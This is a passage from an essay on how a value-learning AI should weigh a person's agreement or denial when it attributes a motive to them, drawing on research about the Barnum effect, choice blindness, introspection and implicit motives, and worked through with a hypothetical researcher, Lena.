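Some of the discomfort came from misrepresentation, as when the tool turned a single request into a lasting habit. The rest came from inferences that were correct but did not fit the use people expected. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. People were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, rating their comfort at 1.74 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising. Participants wanted to correct the wrong inferences, but often wanted only to restrict who could use the right ones. To decide whether an inference was right, they looked at the messages it came from.

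Yun and colleagues asked about values on a general questionnaire, and Monteiro and colleagues asked about personal information of all kinds. Neither study focused on unflattering hidden motives, so their participants' curiosity is weak evidence of how Lena would react to hearing that she works partly for status.

### Descriptions that fit everyone

Monteiro and colleagues' figure of 77 per cent would mean more if we knew how often people accept descriptions that have nothing to do with them. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, a typed sketch with the student's name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had found in an astrology book. Only five students rated the sketch below 4 out of 5, and the group marked an average of 10.2 statements as true.

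That is 78 per cent, close to the 77 per cent in Monteiro and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough, because the rating scales differed and many of the newer inferences were more specific. The earlier study also included no deliberately false inferences, so we can't tell how much of its 77 per cent is due to accuracy.

Forer's sketch began, "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Of the 39 students, 28 marked this as true. If a value learner told every malaria researcher the same thing, many would probably agree, whatever was in their records.

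Forer argued that almost every trait is present in everyone to some degree, and that people differ in how strong it is. When someone confirms a statement that is true of nearly everybody, such as "You care about recognition", we learn nothing about them in particular. "You would take a project that helps fewer patients if it brought you more credit" is more informative because it isn't true of nearly everybody, and Lena could check it against her own decisions. Forer also concluded that whole sketches mislead people more than single statements do, which is a reason to ask about one motive at a time.

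In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of the later research, however, Dickson and Kelly (1985) point out that people accept many of these statements because they are true. They also report that people often recognise specific false statements about themselves, and that students who rated accuracy and uniqueness separately called a generic sketch accurate but not unique to them. A value learner can therefore ask Lena whether recognition influences her more than it influences her colleagues.

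Dickson and Kelly found that people accept flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones. Agreeing that one has an unflattering motive may therefore be stronger evidence than agreeing with one of Forer's statements, and denying it may be weaker evidence. The tone of a whole sketch also affected whether people accepted the negative statements in it, so surrounding the claim about status with praise could change Lena's answer without making it more reliable.

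### Defending a choice one never made

If Lena agrees, she will probably explain why, perhaps by recalling a time when she enjoyed the attention. Such explanations are convincing, but people give them just as readily for choices they did not make.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in only 13 per cent of 354 trials, and in no more than 26 per cent when the researchers included everything people reported later. When they did not notice, they explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones,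 and some named features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

It also occurs with questions people care about more. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered participants' answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign. The participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes.

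In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts. In two experiments with 140 and 232 people, participants marked on a scale how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, then went over four of their answers with the experimenter. The software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. When they rated the same proposals again a week later, their new ratings were on the opposite side from the original for 41 per cent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second, compared with 12 and 17 per cent for unaltered answers.

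These percentages overstate the average effect, because people tended to accept changes to opinions they had held less firmly. When the altered answers that participants corrected are also counted, the alteration moved opinions by about 5 points on a 100-point scale after a week in the first experiment and about 7 in the second. This is still a lot for one brief conversation in which nobody argued for anything.

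Asking people to give reasons made the shift larger. Among those who accepted an altered answer, opinions moved about 10 points over the week if they had only confirmed the answer, and about 20 if they had also explained it. Even people who eventually corrected the answer moved further towards it the longer they had spent on it. A value learner that asks Lena to explain why recognition matters to her before she has agreed that it does would repeat the condition that changed people most.

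These findings have limits. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions in a similar study in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident in altered answers than in real ones, even when they had not noticed the change, so a value learner should ask how sure people are. *Depolarizing American voters*, which gave people false feedback about their political attitudes, notes that the feedback flattered them by making them appear open-minded, and that unflattering feedback might have had different results. Strandberg and colleagues leave open whether the method would change people's values as well as their opinions.

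### How an attribution can make itself true

Strandberg and colleagues explain the shifts by self-perception, the idea that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they appear to have said and done, as they do with other people's attitudes. If that is right, a value learner that tells Lena what motivates her gives her new evidence about herself, and she may act on it.

Suppose the status model is wrong and Lena accepts it anyway. She remembers enjoying a prize ceremony and reinterprets an old decision in light of it. When the next prominent project comes up, she assumes she wants it for the recognition and takes it. The value learner adds this choice to her record, which the status model now fits better. The inference may have created the motive or only changed what Lena believes about herself, but the designer sees a correct prediction either way.

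A person who at first denies a false suggestion may still come to believe it. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe this after first denying it.

Telling Lena a correct inference can also make the status model seem wrong, because she may dislike what she learns and start choosing obscure projects. So the value learner should judge the model only on choices she made before she heard about it. To test whether hearing an inference changes people's choices, a designer can withhold it from a random half of a group of volunteers for a few months and compare the later choices of the two halves.

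Designers who use the endorsement standard have another reason to run such a comparison, because a system that can change what people accept can make its own inferences meet that standard.

### How to ask

The value learner should first ask Lena to explain her choices in her own words. It should record her answer so that it has an account its own inference has not influenced. It can then show her the evidence for and against the inference. She should see all 30 choices, including the 14 times she took public credit and the 6 times she passed it up, and be able to open each one and correct any mistakes.

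The AI should offer rival explanations along with the one it favours. For Lena, the rivals are a bias towards prominent projects, a bias set off by the prospect of credit, and a wish for the grants that credit brings. The list should also include chance and "something else", with all the options in random order and worded equally neutrally. Lena may still choose the explanation she finds most flattering, so her choice doesn't settle the matter, but the AI can use it to decide what to test next. If she chooses the grants explanation, for example, the career-end prize described earlier would be a good test.

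Next, the value learner should ask two separate questions: "Does the prospect of recognition affect which projects you choose?" and "If so, do you want me to look for projects that bring you more of it?" If it asked only "Do you value recognition?" and she said no, it couldn't tell whether she was denying that recognition affects her choices or admitting that it does but rejecting it as a value. Even if she says yes to the first of the two questions, the effect could be a bias rather than something she values. After each answer, the value learner should ask how sure she is.

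To judge how strongly a person's agreement supports an attribution, the designer also needs to know how often people agree with false ones. The value learner can mix in a few false attributions, such as a claim that Lena prefers projects with more travel when her record shows no such preference. These should be about as specific, plausible and unflattering as the real attributions, because people easily reject absurd claims and readily accept compliments. People may keep believing the false attributions, so they should agree beforehand to a test that includes some, and learn which they were as soon as it ends. It would be better still to run this part with volunteers rather than ordinary users.

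The value learner should ask again after a week or more, without repeating its case or reminding Lena of what she said. It should compare the two answers using its own record instead of her memory. Three weeks after his demonstration, Forer asked 32 of the students to recall how highly they had rated the sketch. Eight remembered a lower rating than they had given, and none remembered a higher one.

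If Lena says no, the value learner should record that and stop. If it went over the evidence again until she agreed, her agreement would reflect her patience more than her motives. She can reopen the subject, and the value learner may too if it has substantially new evidence.

### What a yes is worth

Suppose that a trial with volunteers finds that people accept 75 per cent of well-supported attributions and 60 per cent of false ones. If we treat the well-supported attributions as true, a yes multiplies the odds that an attribution is true by

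0.75/0.60 = 1.25.

A yes would raise the probability of an attribution that was as likely to be true as false to about 56 per cent. For Lena, it would raise the probability of the status model from about 85 per cent, where it stood after the anonymous projects, to about 88 per cent. Each visible choice among her first 20 multiplied the odds of status over random slips by 1.75, so on these figures her agreement is weaker evidence than one more visible choice.

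This estimate is slightly too low because some well-supported attributions will be false. If a fifth of them were false, and people accepted those at the same 60 per cent rate, they must have accepted about 79 per cent of the true ones, and the multiplier would be 1.31.

Asking more often doesn't solve the problem. Five yeses from Lena would multiply the odds by about 3 if they were independent, but they probably all come from the same readiness to agree. It would help far more to use specific wording and offer rival explanations, so that people accept fewer false attributions. If people accepted only 15 per cent of false attributions and still accepted 75 per cent of well-supported ones, a single yes would multiply the odds by 5.

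Estimating the rates takes a fair amount of data. With 40 attributions of each kind, the 95 per cent margin of error around 1.25 would run from about 0.9 to 1.7, so a yes might provide no evidence for the attribution. With 400 of each, it would run from about 1.1 to 1.4. Lena could never answer that many questions, so the rates have to come from many people, and she may be more or less agreeable than they are.

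### Signs that the procedure is failing

Several patterns in people's answers should make a designer distrust the procedure:

- People accept false attributions almost as often as well-supported ones.
- They accept explanations that cannot both be true, for example that recognition never affects their choices and that it usually decides them.
- Agreement rises with the length of the conversation or the number of times the system asks, although the evidence has not changed.
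- People say yes but are less sure of it than of their other answers, or say no when asked again a week later.
- Their explanations repeat the system's wording and add no examples of their own.
- People who have heard the inference start to behave more as it predicts, while similar people who have not heard it carry on as before.
- A new version of the system wins more agreement without predicting new choices any better.

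If people accept false attributions as readily as they accept well-supported ones, the value learner should give their agreement no weight. If the inference is changing how people behave, the designer should stop showing it to them until the cause is clear.

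## Deciding how much a denial counts

Suppose Lena looks through her 30 choices and says the prospect of recognition doesn't affect which projects she takes. Unlike a disavowal, this denial could be settled by facts about the motive. The value learner has to decide how much her answer should lower its estimated probability that she has the motive.

How much a denial counts depends on how often people with the motive would deny it, compared with people without it. If nearly everyone denies wanting status, whether they want it or not, a denial is almost uninformative. If most people who want status would admit it when asked fairly, Lena's denial is strong evidence that she doesn't. People without the motive will usually deny it, so most of the uncertainty is about how often people with it would deny it too. Some of them may not have noticed the motive, or may have avoided noticing it, and others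 may prefer to keep it to themselves.

### Do people know what moved them?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make the classic case against trusting people on this subject in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

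Some denials concern more serious matters. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present. Their participants insisted that the bystanders had made no difference, no matter how the researchers asked.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who are asked why they did something judge which causes would be plausible, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having participants read a long file about a job applicant, varying five details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect them. The two groups gave almost the same answers, with correlations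 between 0.77 and 0.99. Both were right about what affects judgements of intelligence, but participants' reports had little or no relation to the details' real effects on how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed.

If Lena answers this way, her denial reveals only her theory of why people work on malaria. The value learner could have predicted it from folk psychology without asking her. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting a report as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer given a general description of the situation.

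Nisbett and Wilson's findings may not apply to Lena. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper could then be right about how she compared the stockings and still not know why the comparison favoured the right-hand pair. Position was also not a reason for wanting the stockings. A wish for recognition is more like an emotion or a plan, and Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. Lena would be more like the shoppers if she had a bias towards prominent projects, which she would be unlikely to notice.

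*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence for self-report. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, with nine attributes listed for each option. They then reported how much each attribute had counted, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Many people had chosen homes by a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. When 147 decision scientists guessed the result for homes, their guesses averaged 0.44.

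Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for accuracy. The participants' reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and about five times as much for films. This test is harder than the one Nisbett and Wilson proposed because the observers had the full record of choices. A value learner is in much the same position, so it has good reason to take Lena's answer seriously even after studying her record.

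But people have little reason to hide that they care about kitchens. In social choices, Morris and colleagues warn, people may be motivated to stay ignorant of what influences them, or may not want to reveal it. People's accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the researchers' measures, including questionnaires about self-insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate. Lena's confidence that she knows herself well is therefore weak evidence that her denial is accurate.

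A designer could adapt the method by asking Lena to choose between invented pairs of projects, each described by patients helped, public credit, funding and travel. Afterwards, she would say how much each factor counted in her choices. If her reports were accurate for everything except credit, she would seem to have a blind spot about credit. If they were poor for every factor, her denial would be weak evidence because she is generally poor at reporting what influences her choices. However, seeing credit on the list might make her choose more modestly than usual.

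Simine Vazire's *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) suggests when people are likely to judge themselves well. She had 165 participants rate their own personalities, collected ratings from their friends and from strangers, and compared all the ratings with behavioural tests. Participants were the best judges of traits related to anxiety, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, where people strongly want a flattering answer. A wish for status is both hard to see and unflattering, so Lena has better access to the evidence than her colleagues but more reason to misread it. With her permission, the value learner could also ask some of her colleagues.

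The wording of the question matters too. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014), Hahn, Judd and colleagues asked people to predict their own scores on Implicit Association Tests about five social groups. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though people's stated attitudes matched their scores poorly. Lena might similarly deny that she cares about recognition, yet correctly predict that she would choose prominent projects less often if nobody would know. The value learner should ask for that prediction, since she can make it without accepting an unflattering description of herself.

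### Could Lena be deceiving herself?

In *The Elephant in the Brain*, Simler and Hanson argued that people hide their motives better when they don't know them. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) gives the fullest statement of this idea. Liars can give themselves away, and keeping up a lie takes mental effort. People who believe their own false story avoid both problems, and they may also face less retribution if found out. Lena's colleagues probably trust a researcher who cares about patients more than one who wants to be famous. If she does want to be famous, she could benefit from not knowing it.

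On this theory, many people who have an unflattering motive will sincerely deny it. A denial is therefore less informative, but it isn't evidence of the motive, because people without the motive will sincerely deny it too.

Some evidence for the theory concerns the benefits of an inflated self-image. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* cites a 2012 finding by the psychologist Cameron Anderson that overconfident people seem more competent to others and have higher status. But someone can be overconfident without knowing the truth at any level.

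The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this a general objection. In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011), he argues that self-deception requires two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one inaccurate, and that the part of the mind with the accurate representation must control what the other part learns. Otherwise the person is just mistaken, much as a thermostat can be inaccurate without being self-deceived.

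Pinker accepts the theory when there is someone else to fool, but rejects it when the supposed benefit is private, as when people are said to exaggerate their chances to motivate themselves. Suppose a venture with a 35 per cent chance of success is worth trying. A mind that acts only when the chance seems better than even would have to believe a false figure, such as 70 per cent, to try it. It would be simpler to act whenever the chance is above 30 per cent and keep the true figure, which may be useful for other decisions.

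Lena has an audience, so the theory could apply to her. Her choices on the anonymous projects suggest that credit influences her. They don't show that she hides this from herself, since someone who had just failed to notice it would make the same choices and give the same denial. The difference hardly matters for estimating whether the motive exists, because she would deny it sincerely in either case. It matters more for how to ask. A promise of privacy may get someone to admit a motive she is hiding, but not one she doesn't know about.

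### Motives in made-up stories

Some psychologists measure people's motives without asking about them. In the Picture Story Exercise, people write a short story about each of several pictures, such as a ship's captain, two trapeze artists or a couple by a river. Trained coders then mark the passages that express a concern with achievement (pleasure in mastering difficult tasks), affiliation (pleasure in close and friendly relationships) or power (pleasure in having an impact on others). Researchers developed the coding rules by arousing a motive in some people and looking at how their stories changed. Psychologists call the motives measured this way implicit motives.

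None of the three is quite a wish for recognition. Power is probably the closest, though Lena could enjoy having an impact without caring who gets the credit.

The stories agree very little with what people report about themselves. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) covers 56 samples with 6,151 people who had both written stories and described their own motives. After excluding two samples with selectively reported results, the average correlation was 0.13, so the two measures share less than 2 per cent of their variation. For the power motive the correlation was 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.13, so there may be no relationship. More recent studies tended to find lower correlations.

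These figures are corrected for measurement error, and the overall correlation was about 0.10 before the correction. But for the stories, the correction relied on how well coders agreed. Coders can agree perfectly about a set of stories even if the same person would have written quite different ones a month later. If people's scores vary a lot from one occasion to the next, the true correlation could be higher.

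The low correlation could mean that people misreport their motives. Köllner and Schultheiss expected this to affect the power motive most, because people admire ambition and friendliness more than a wish to dominate. Power did have the lowest correlation, but the margins of error for the three motives overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

The other reading, which they prefer, is that the two methods measure different things. The stories reflect what a person finds rewarding, and the questionnaires reflect the values, beliefs and goals that make up the person's self-image. In that case Lena could write stories full of influential people and truthfully report that influence isn't one of her goals. (Whether people are better off when their goals fit their implicit motives is a separate question, which bears on the choice of standard.)

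The low correlation is consistent with both readings. To find out which is right, researchers could adapt the method of Hahn and colleagues and ask people to predict what their stories will show. If people predicted well, that would mean they know about the motive but don't count it among their goals. Until then, a designer can't treat the correlation of 0.04 as a measure of how often people wrongly deny a wish for power, because on the second reading many of those who deny it would be answering correctly.

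Coding the stories used to take experts a long time, which limited the method's use. In *Automatic Implicit Motive Codings Are at Least as Accurate as Humans’*, Nilsson, Runge and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do it, using 85,028 sentences that experts had coded. On people whose stories were not in the training data, the models' scores agreed with the experts' at 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the motive. The paper's supplement gives 0.75 to 0.82 as the usual agreement between human coders. Three new coders reviewed sentences on which the models and the original experts strongly disagreed, and sided with the models 85 per cent of the time. The models also reproduced the results of two classic experiments that had aroused people's motives.

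A later test looks less favourable. *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (2026) ran three automated coders on 1,358 sentences from the manual that human coders train on. Nilsson and colleagues' models correlated with the correct codes at between 0.60 and 0.71. Human trainees are expected to reach agreement above 0.85 before they code anything else, and one of the other automated coders came close, at 0.77 to 0.86. Much of the apparent decline comes from scoring single sentences instead of whole people, because errors on single sentences partly cancel out when a person has written many sentences. In the supplement, the sentence-level correlations for new stories are 0.67 to 0.74.

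The models' agreement with experts also depends on which picture a story is about. In an earlier version of the models, agreement about achievement was 0.86 for stories about a picture called "applause" but only 0.19 for stories about the couple by the river. A value learner that read Lena's emails instead of her stories would have text even further from what the models were trained on. She writes about grants and prizes because her job requires it, and a coder could easily mistake this for a motive.

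Even a perfect automated coder would only reproduce the human coders' scores, so its agreement with them wouldn't show that the scores measure what motivates a person. If her story scores contradicted her denial, the value learner would have another hypothesis to test against her choices, but no grounds to overrule her.

### When a denial is taken as proof

The evidence discussed so far can at most make a denial uninformative. Psychoanalysis offers a more dangerous idea, that a denial can confirm what the person denies. On this view, a patient who rejects an interpretation is resisting it because it is true. A language model trained on a lot of popular psychology could easily produce the same reasoning about Lena, such as writing that her irritation shows the question touched a nerve.

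In *Constructions in Analysis* (1937), Sigmund Freud answered a critic who complained that analysts play "heads I win, tails you lose", because they count a patient's yes as agreement and a no as resistance. Freud replied that he took neither answer at face value. He gave a yes little weight unless the patient then produced new memories that fitted the interpretation and extended it. He thought a no usually meant that the interpretation was incomplete, and only rarely that it was wrong. This is more careful than the critic's version, but it still gives a patient's disagreement almost no weight against the analyst's theory.

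The philosopher Karl Popper thought this was a fault of the whole theory. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation, the redirection of an impulse towards something admirable. If a theory can explain any outcome, no outcome is evidence for it. Wang's suggestion to reverse Lena's choice and see whether the model's explanation changes tests for the same fault.

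In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), Adolf Grünbaum argued against Popper that Freud's claims could be tested. His example was Freud's theory that repressed homosexual desire causes paranoia. If that were true, paranoia should become rarer as homosexuality becomes more accepted. His main objection to Freud was that suggestion contaminates evidence from the consulting room. Patients pick up what the analyst expects, so even the new memories Freud relied on may come from the analyst.

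A value learner needs to guard against both faults. To meet Popper's objection, the designer should decide, before asking Lena, how much a no would lower the estimate. Grünbaum's objection is another reason to rely on the choices she made before the value learner raised the subject.

The rules of probability also limit what a denial can prove. Suppose that Lena must either deny the motive or admit it. Then

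P(motive) = P(denial) × P(motive given denial) + P(admission) × P(motive given admission).

The estimate before asking is an average of the two possible estimates afterwards, weighted by how likely each answer is, so it cannot be lower than both. If a denial would raise the estimate, an admission must lower it. If a value learner would become more convinced whatever Lena said, its estimate was too low before it asked.

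A denial could be evidence for the motive. Suppose people who want status are so guarded that 97 per cent of them deny it, while only 90 per cent of people without the motive deny it, because the other 10 per cent modestly say it might play a small part. A denial then multiplies the odds that someone has the motive by 0.97/0.90, or about 1.08, and an admission multiplies them by 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. Anyone who treats Lena's denial as evidence that she wants status must therefore accept that an admission would have been much stronger evidence that she doesn't.

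The same constraint applies if the value learner distinguishes angry denials from calm ones. It can count anger as a sign of the motive only if people with the motive get angry more often than people without it. That is far from obvious, because false accusations make people angry too. And if angry denials raise the estimate, at least one other possible response must lower it.

### What Lena's denial is worth

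The evidence from the anonymous projects favoured the status model over a bias towards prominent projects by 6.8 to 1. If we leave out random slips, which Lena's first 20 choices made unlikely, this gives the status model a probability of about 87 per cent, compared with the earlier figure of 85 per cent, which allowed for slips. Neither figure accounts for what Lena says about herself. Her original statement that she doesn't work for status and her answer now probably come from the same belief, so the value learner should count them as one denial.

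Suppose that 95 per cent of people without the motive would deny it, and that the other 5 per cent would say yes out of modesty or a wish to be agreeable. If 80 per cent of people with the motive would also deny it, the odds after Lena's denial are

6.8 × 0.80/0.95 ≈ 5.7,

or a probability of about 85 per cent. Her denial has changed almost nothing. If only 20 per cent of people with the motive would deny it, the odds are

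6.8 × 0.20/0.95 ≈ 1.4,

or about 59 per cent, and the question is nearly open again.

| Share of people with the motive who would deny it | Probability of the motive if Lena denies it | Probability if she admits it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 87% |
| 80% | 85% | 96% |
| 50% | 78% | 99% |
| 20% | 59% | 99% |
| 5% | 26% | 99% |

The denial would make the motive less likely than not only if fewer than about 14 per cent of people with the motive would deny it. That rate seems too low for a wish for status, since Kim and Pettit found that people tend to conceal it. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that people often know what they weigh in a choice, which would lower the rate. But none of these studies measured how many people deny a wish for recognition that they really have, so any single figure would be a guess.

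The 95 per cent figure also needs checking. In the imaginary trial from the previous section, people denied 40 per cent of false attributions and 25 per cent of well-supported ones. At those rates, a denial would multiply the odds that the person has the motive by 0.25/0.40, leaving the probability at about 81 per cent. The designer has to measure both rates with the same question, asked in the same way.

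The calculation also counts a bias triggered by the prospect of credit under the status model. The question was whether recognition affects Lena's choices, and the true answer is yes in both cases. She may be less likely to notice such a bias than a wish for recognition, which is another reason to expect a high rate of denial.

### Measuring how often people deny a motive they have

To measure the rates, a designer needs people whose motives are known from something other than their answers. The most direct way is to recruit a few hundred volunteers in jobs like Lena's and have them choose among projects twice, first with public credit and then without it. Some will switch to less prominent projects the second time. The designer then asks everyone whether recognition affects their choices and compares the rate of denial among those who switched with the rate among those who did not.

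The behavioural test will put some people in the wrong group, which makes denials look less informative than they are. Suppose 50 per cent of people with the motive deny having it, as do 95 per cent of people without it. If 15 per cent of each group belong in the other, the designer will observe denial rates of about 57 and 88 per cent. A denial will then seem to multiply the odds that a person has the motive by 0.64 instead of 0.53. This is easy to correct if the designer can estimate the test's error rate, for example by repeating the test.

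A randomised experiment avoids the need to classify individuals. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The researchers used this increase to estimate how many students had been influenced, then compared the estimate with how many said they had been. For some words, nobody reported an influence. For others, up to 2.44 times as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced, so people also report influences that never happened.

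With volunteers, a designer could offer public credit on a random half of the prominent projects. The designer could then compare how much more often people chose those projects, a rough measure of credit's effect across the group, with how many people say credit influenced them. A second group that was never offered credit could answer the same question about another feature of the projects, which would show how readily people report influences that did not occur.

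It would also help to know how many denials are deliberate. Volunteers could roll a die in private, answer yes if they get a six, and otherwise answer honestly. Nobody can then tell what an individual yes means, but the designer can still estimate how many people admit the motive. If a third of the volunteers say yes, about a sixth of all volunteers did so because of the die. The other sixth come from the five-sixths who answered honestly, so about 20 per cent of people admit the motive. If only 5 per cent admit it when asked openly, some of the others were hiding it, and stronger guarantees of privacy would make Lena's denial more informative. If the rate is the same both ways, the people who wrongly deny the motive probably don't know they have it, or don't trust the die.

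All these rates describe groups, and Lena may know herself better or worse than most people. If the value learner has no measured rates, it should use the whole range from 59 to 85 per cent. Choosing 80 per cent as the rate of denial because it protects the model's original inference would also ignore her answer, though less obviously.

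## Using the more accurate model as the standard

Suppose the evidence outweighs Lena's denial, and the value learner is fairly confident that the prospect of recognition affects which projects she takes. Suppose also that the model that best predicts her behavior includes recognition among her goals. Under the predictive standard, recognition is then one of her values, and an assistant should help her get more of it. The model's accuracy alone is a weak reason to accept this. The better reasons concern what can go wrong when an AI relies on people's own accounts of what they want.

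### Conscious values as a social strategy

Armstrong, who introduced normative assumptions, proposes to build a person's values from their preferences, including their meta-preferences. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, or about how others should infer them. For example, Lena has a meta-preference if she wishes status did not influence her.

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, objects that this proposal draws only on the conscious part of the mind. He borrows a comparison from the writer Sarah Constantin. In a role-playing game, a player designs a character, who then has to act with the strengths and tastes the player chose. The character stands for everything a person consciously experiences, including their feelings, opinions and sense of who they are. The player stands for the underlying learning process that produced all this and keeps revising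 it according to what has worked.

On this view, someone may want to be more generous because the learning process found that people admire generosity. A wish for consistent preferences may support an identity as a logical thinker, which also brings social rewards. Armstrong would use such wishes to settle conflicts among a person's values, but Sotala suspects they are further strategies of the same kind. Lena's wish to work only for patients could have a similar origin. If so, a value learner that let this wish overrule the status model would be deferring to the strategy the model had detected.

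One reader replied to Sotala that people get to decide which level counts, and that a character need not care what the player wants. Sotala answered with a deliberately silly example. Someone sincerely wants the world to contain as much cheesecake as possible, because they feel unsafe and part of their brain has come to associate cheesecake with safety. An AI that takes the conscious wish at face value fills the world with cheesecake, but the person feels no safer, and their elaborate theories about why cheesecake is the best use of matter begin to seem hollow.

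The example is a good argument against acting on whatever a person says they want, but a weaker one for the predictive standard. The person made a factual mistake about what cheesecake would do for them, and would presumably drop the wish on learning the truth. Our only evidence that the plan failed is the person's disappointment with the result, so their own judgment still decides what counts as success. The case would be harder if they had understood what the cheesecake would do for them and still wanted it. Many ordinary wishes are like this. For example, a parent who wants their children to do well after the parent's death does not expect to feel anything as a result.

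Sotala himself doubts that the player has anything worth calling values. It is a learning system that responds to a stream of rewards, and it has no concept of extinction, or perhaps even of personal survival. The character is the part that thinks about such things. The player may also rewrite some of its own rewards. Sotala compares saying that it has values to saying that a neuron values firing.

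Sotala considers whether the player might at least be trying to avoid bad feelings, since some schools of therapy list a few feelings, such as worthlessness and helplessness, that people supposedly organise their lives around avoiding. But an AI could then satisfy everyone by altering their brains so that they never felt bad, and hardly anyone would call that success. People don't act as if they were aiming for good feelings either. Sotala has a friend who can enter intensely pleasant states through meditation but mostly doesn't bother, partly because pure bliss becomes boring. He guesses that human values belong to some mixture of the two levels, but says he is confused.

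Another problem with treating the player's strategy as the real motive is that the difference between a motive and an evolutionary function also applies to learning within a lifetime. Perhaps Lena grew up kinder because adults praised her for kindness when she was six. The praise would help explain why she cares about strangers with malaria, but she could still care about them for their own sake.

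### Do people thrive on the goals they choose?

Psychologists have studied something similar to Sotala's hypothetical cheesecake eater. They compare the goals people set themselves with their implicit motives, which coders score from stories those people make up. In *Motives and goals*, Schultheiss (2021) reports that across nine studies with 910 people, these motives correlated only about 0.09 with the goals people chose. If the motives determine what people enjoy, many people are working towards things that will give them little pleasure.

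*Personal Goals and Emotional Well-Being* (Brunstein, Grässmann and Schultheiss, 1998) tested whether this matters. In the first study, 98 students rated their progress on their goals and reported their mood 12 times over six days. Progress was associated with better mood only when the goals fitted the student's motives. Taking this fit into account explained about 11 per cent more of the variation in mood. In the second, 127 students each listed two goals about achievement or influence and two about relationships, and the researchers followed them for a semester. Students became happier if they were committed to goals that fitted their motives and had a good chance of reaching them. Those who were strongly committed to goals that did not fit became less happy.

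Schultheiss thinks the second group suffered because pursuing badly fitting goals left them less time for better ones. He calls this a resource allocation trap. An AI that serves only stated goals could make the trap worse by helping people make faster progress toward goals that don't fit them.

He reviews seven studies with more than 600 participants in all, six of which he worked on, and calls the results very consistent. In the three studies where he can compare correlations directly, progress on goals correlated between 0.50 and 0.54 with well-being among people with strong motives. Among people with weak motives, the correlations were 0.06, 0.28 and −0.02, though he says the correlation dropped to zero. In the study with the 0.28 correlation, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

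Two of these three studies also did not test fit in the ordinary sense. The researchers averaged each person's progress over all kinds of goals and added up all their motives, so they compared people whose motives were strong overall with people whose motives were weak. The results suggest that some people get more pleasure from success than others do, but they do not show that a person gets more pleasure from one goal than from another. The two 1998 studies are better evidence on that point because they compared the balance of a person's motives with progress on each kind of goal.

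Later work suggests that the effect is modest. *Realization of affiliation goals, interpersonal identity development, and well-being* (Hofer, Busch and Menon, 2024) studied 939 adolescents in Germany and Zambia. Those who reported more success with their friendship goals also reported higher well-being, with a correlation of 0.39 across the whole sample. The strength of a person's implicit motive for friendship changed how closely success was linked to commitment to a best friend, but this effect explained only about 1 per cent more of the variation in commitment. Hofer and colleagues had expected a small effect because earlier studies of implicit motives had generally found small ones. Schultheiss would reply that an overall correlation can hide a strong link in some people and none in others. Hofer and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether the motive changed the link between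 success and well-being, so the study does not settle this.

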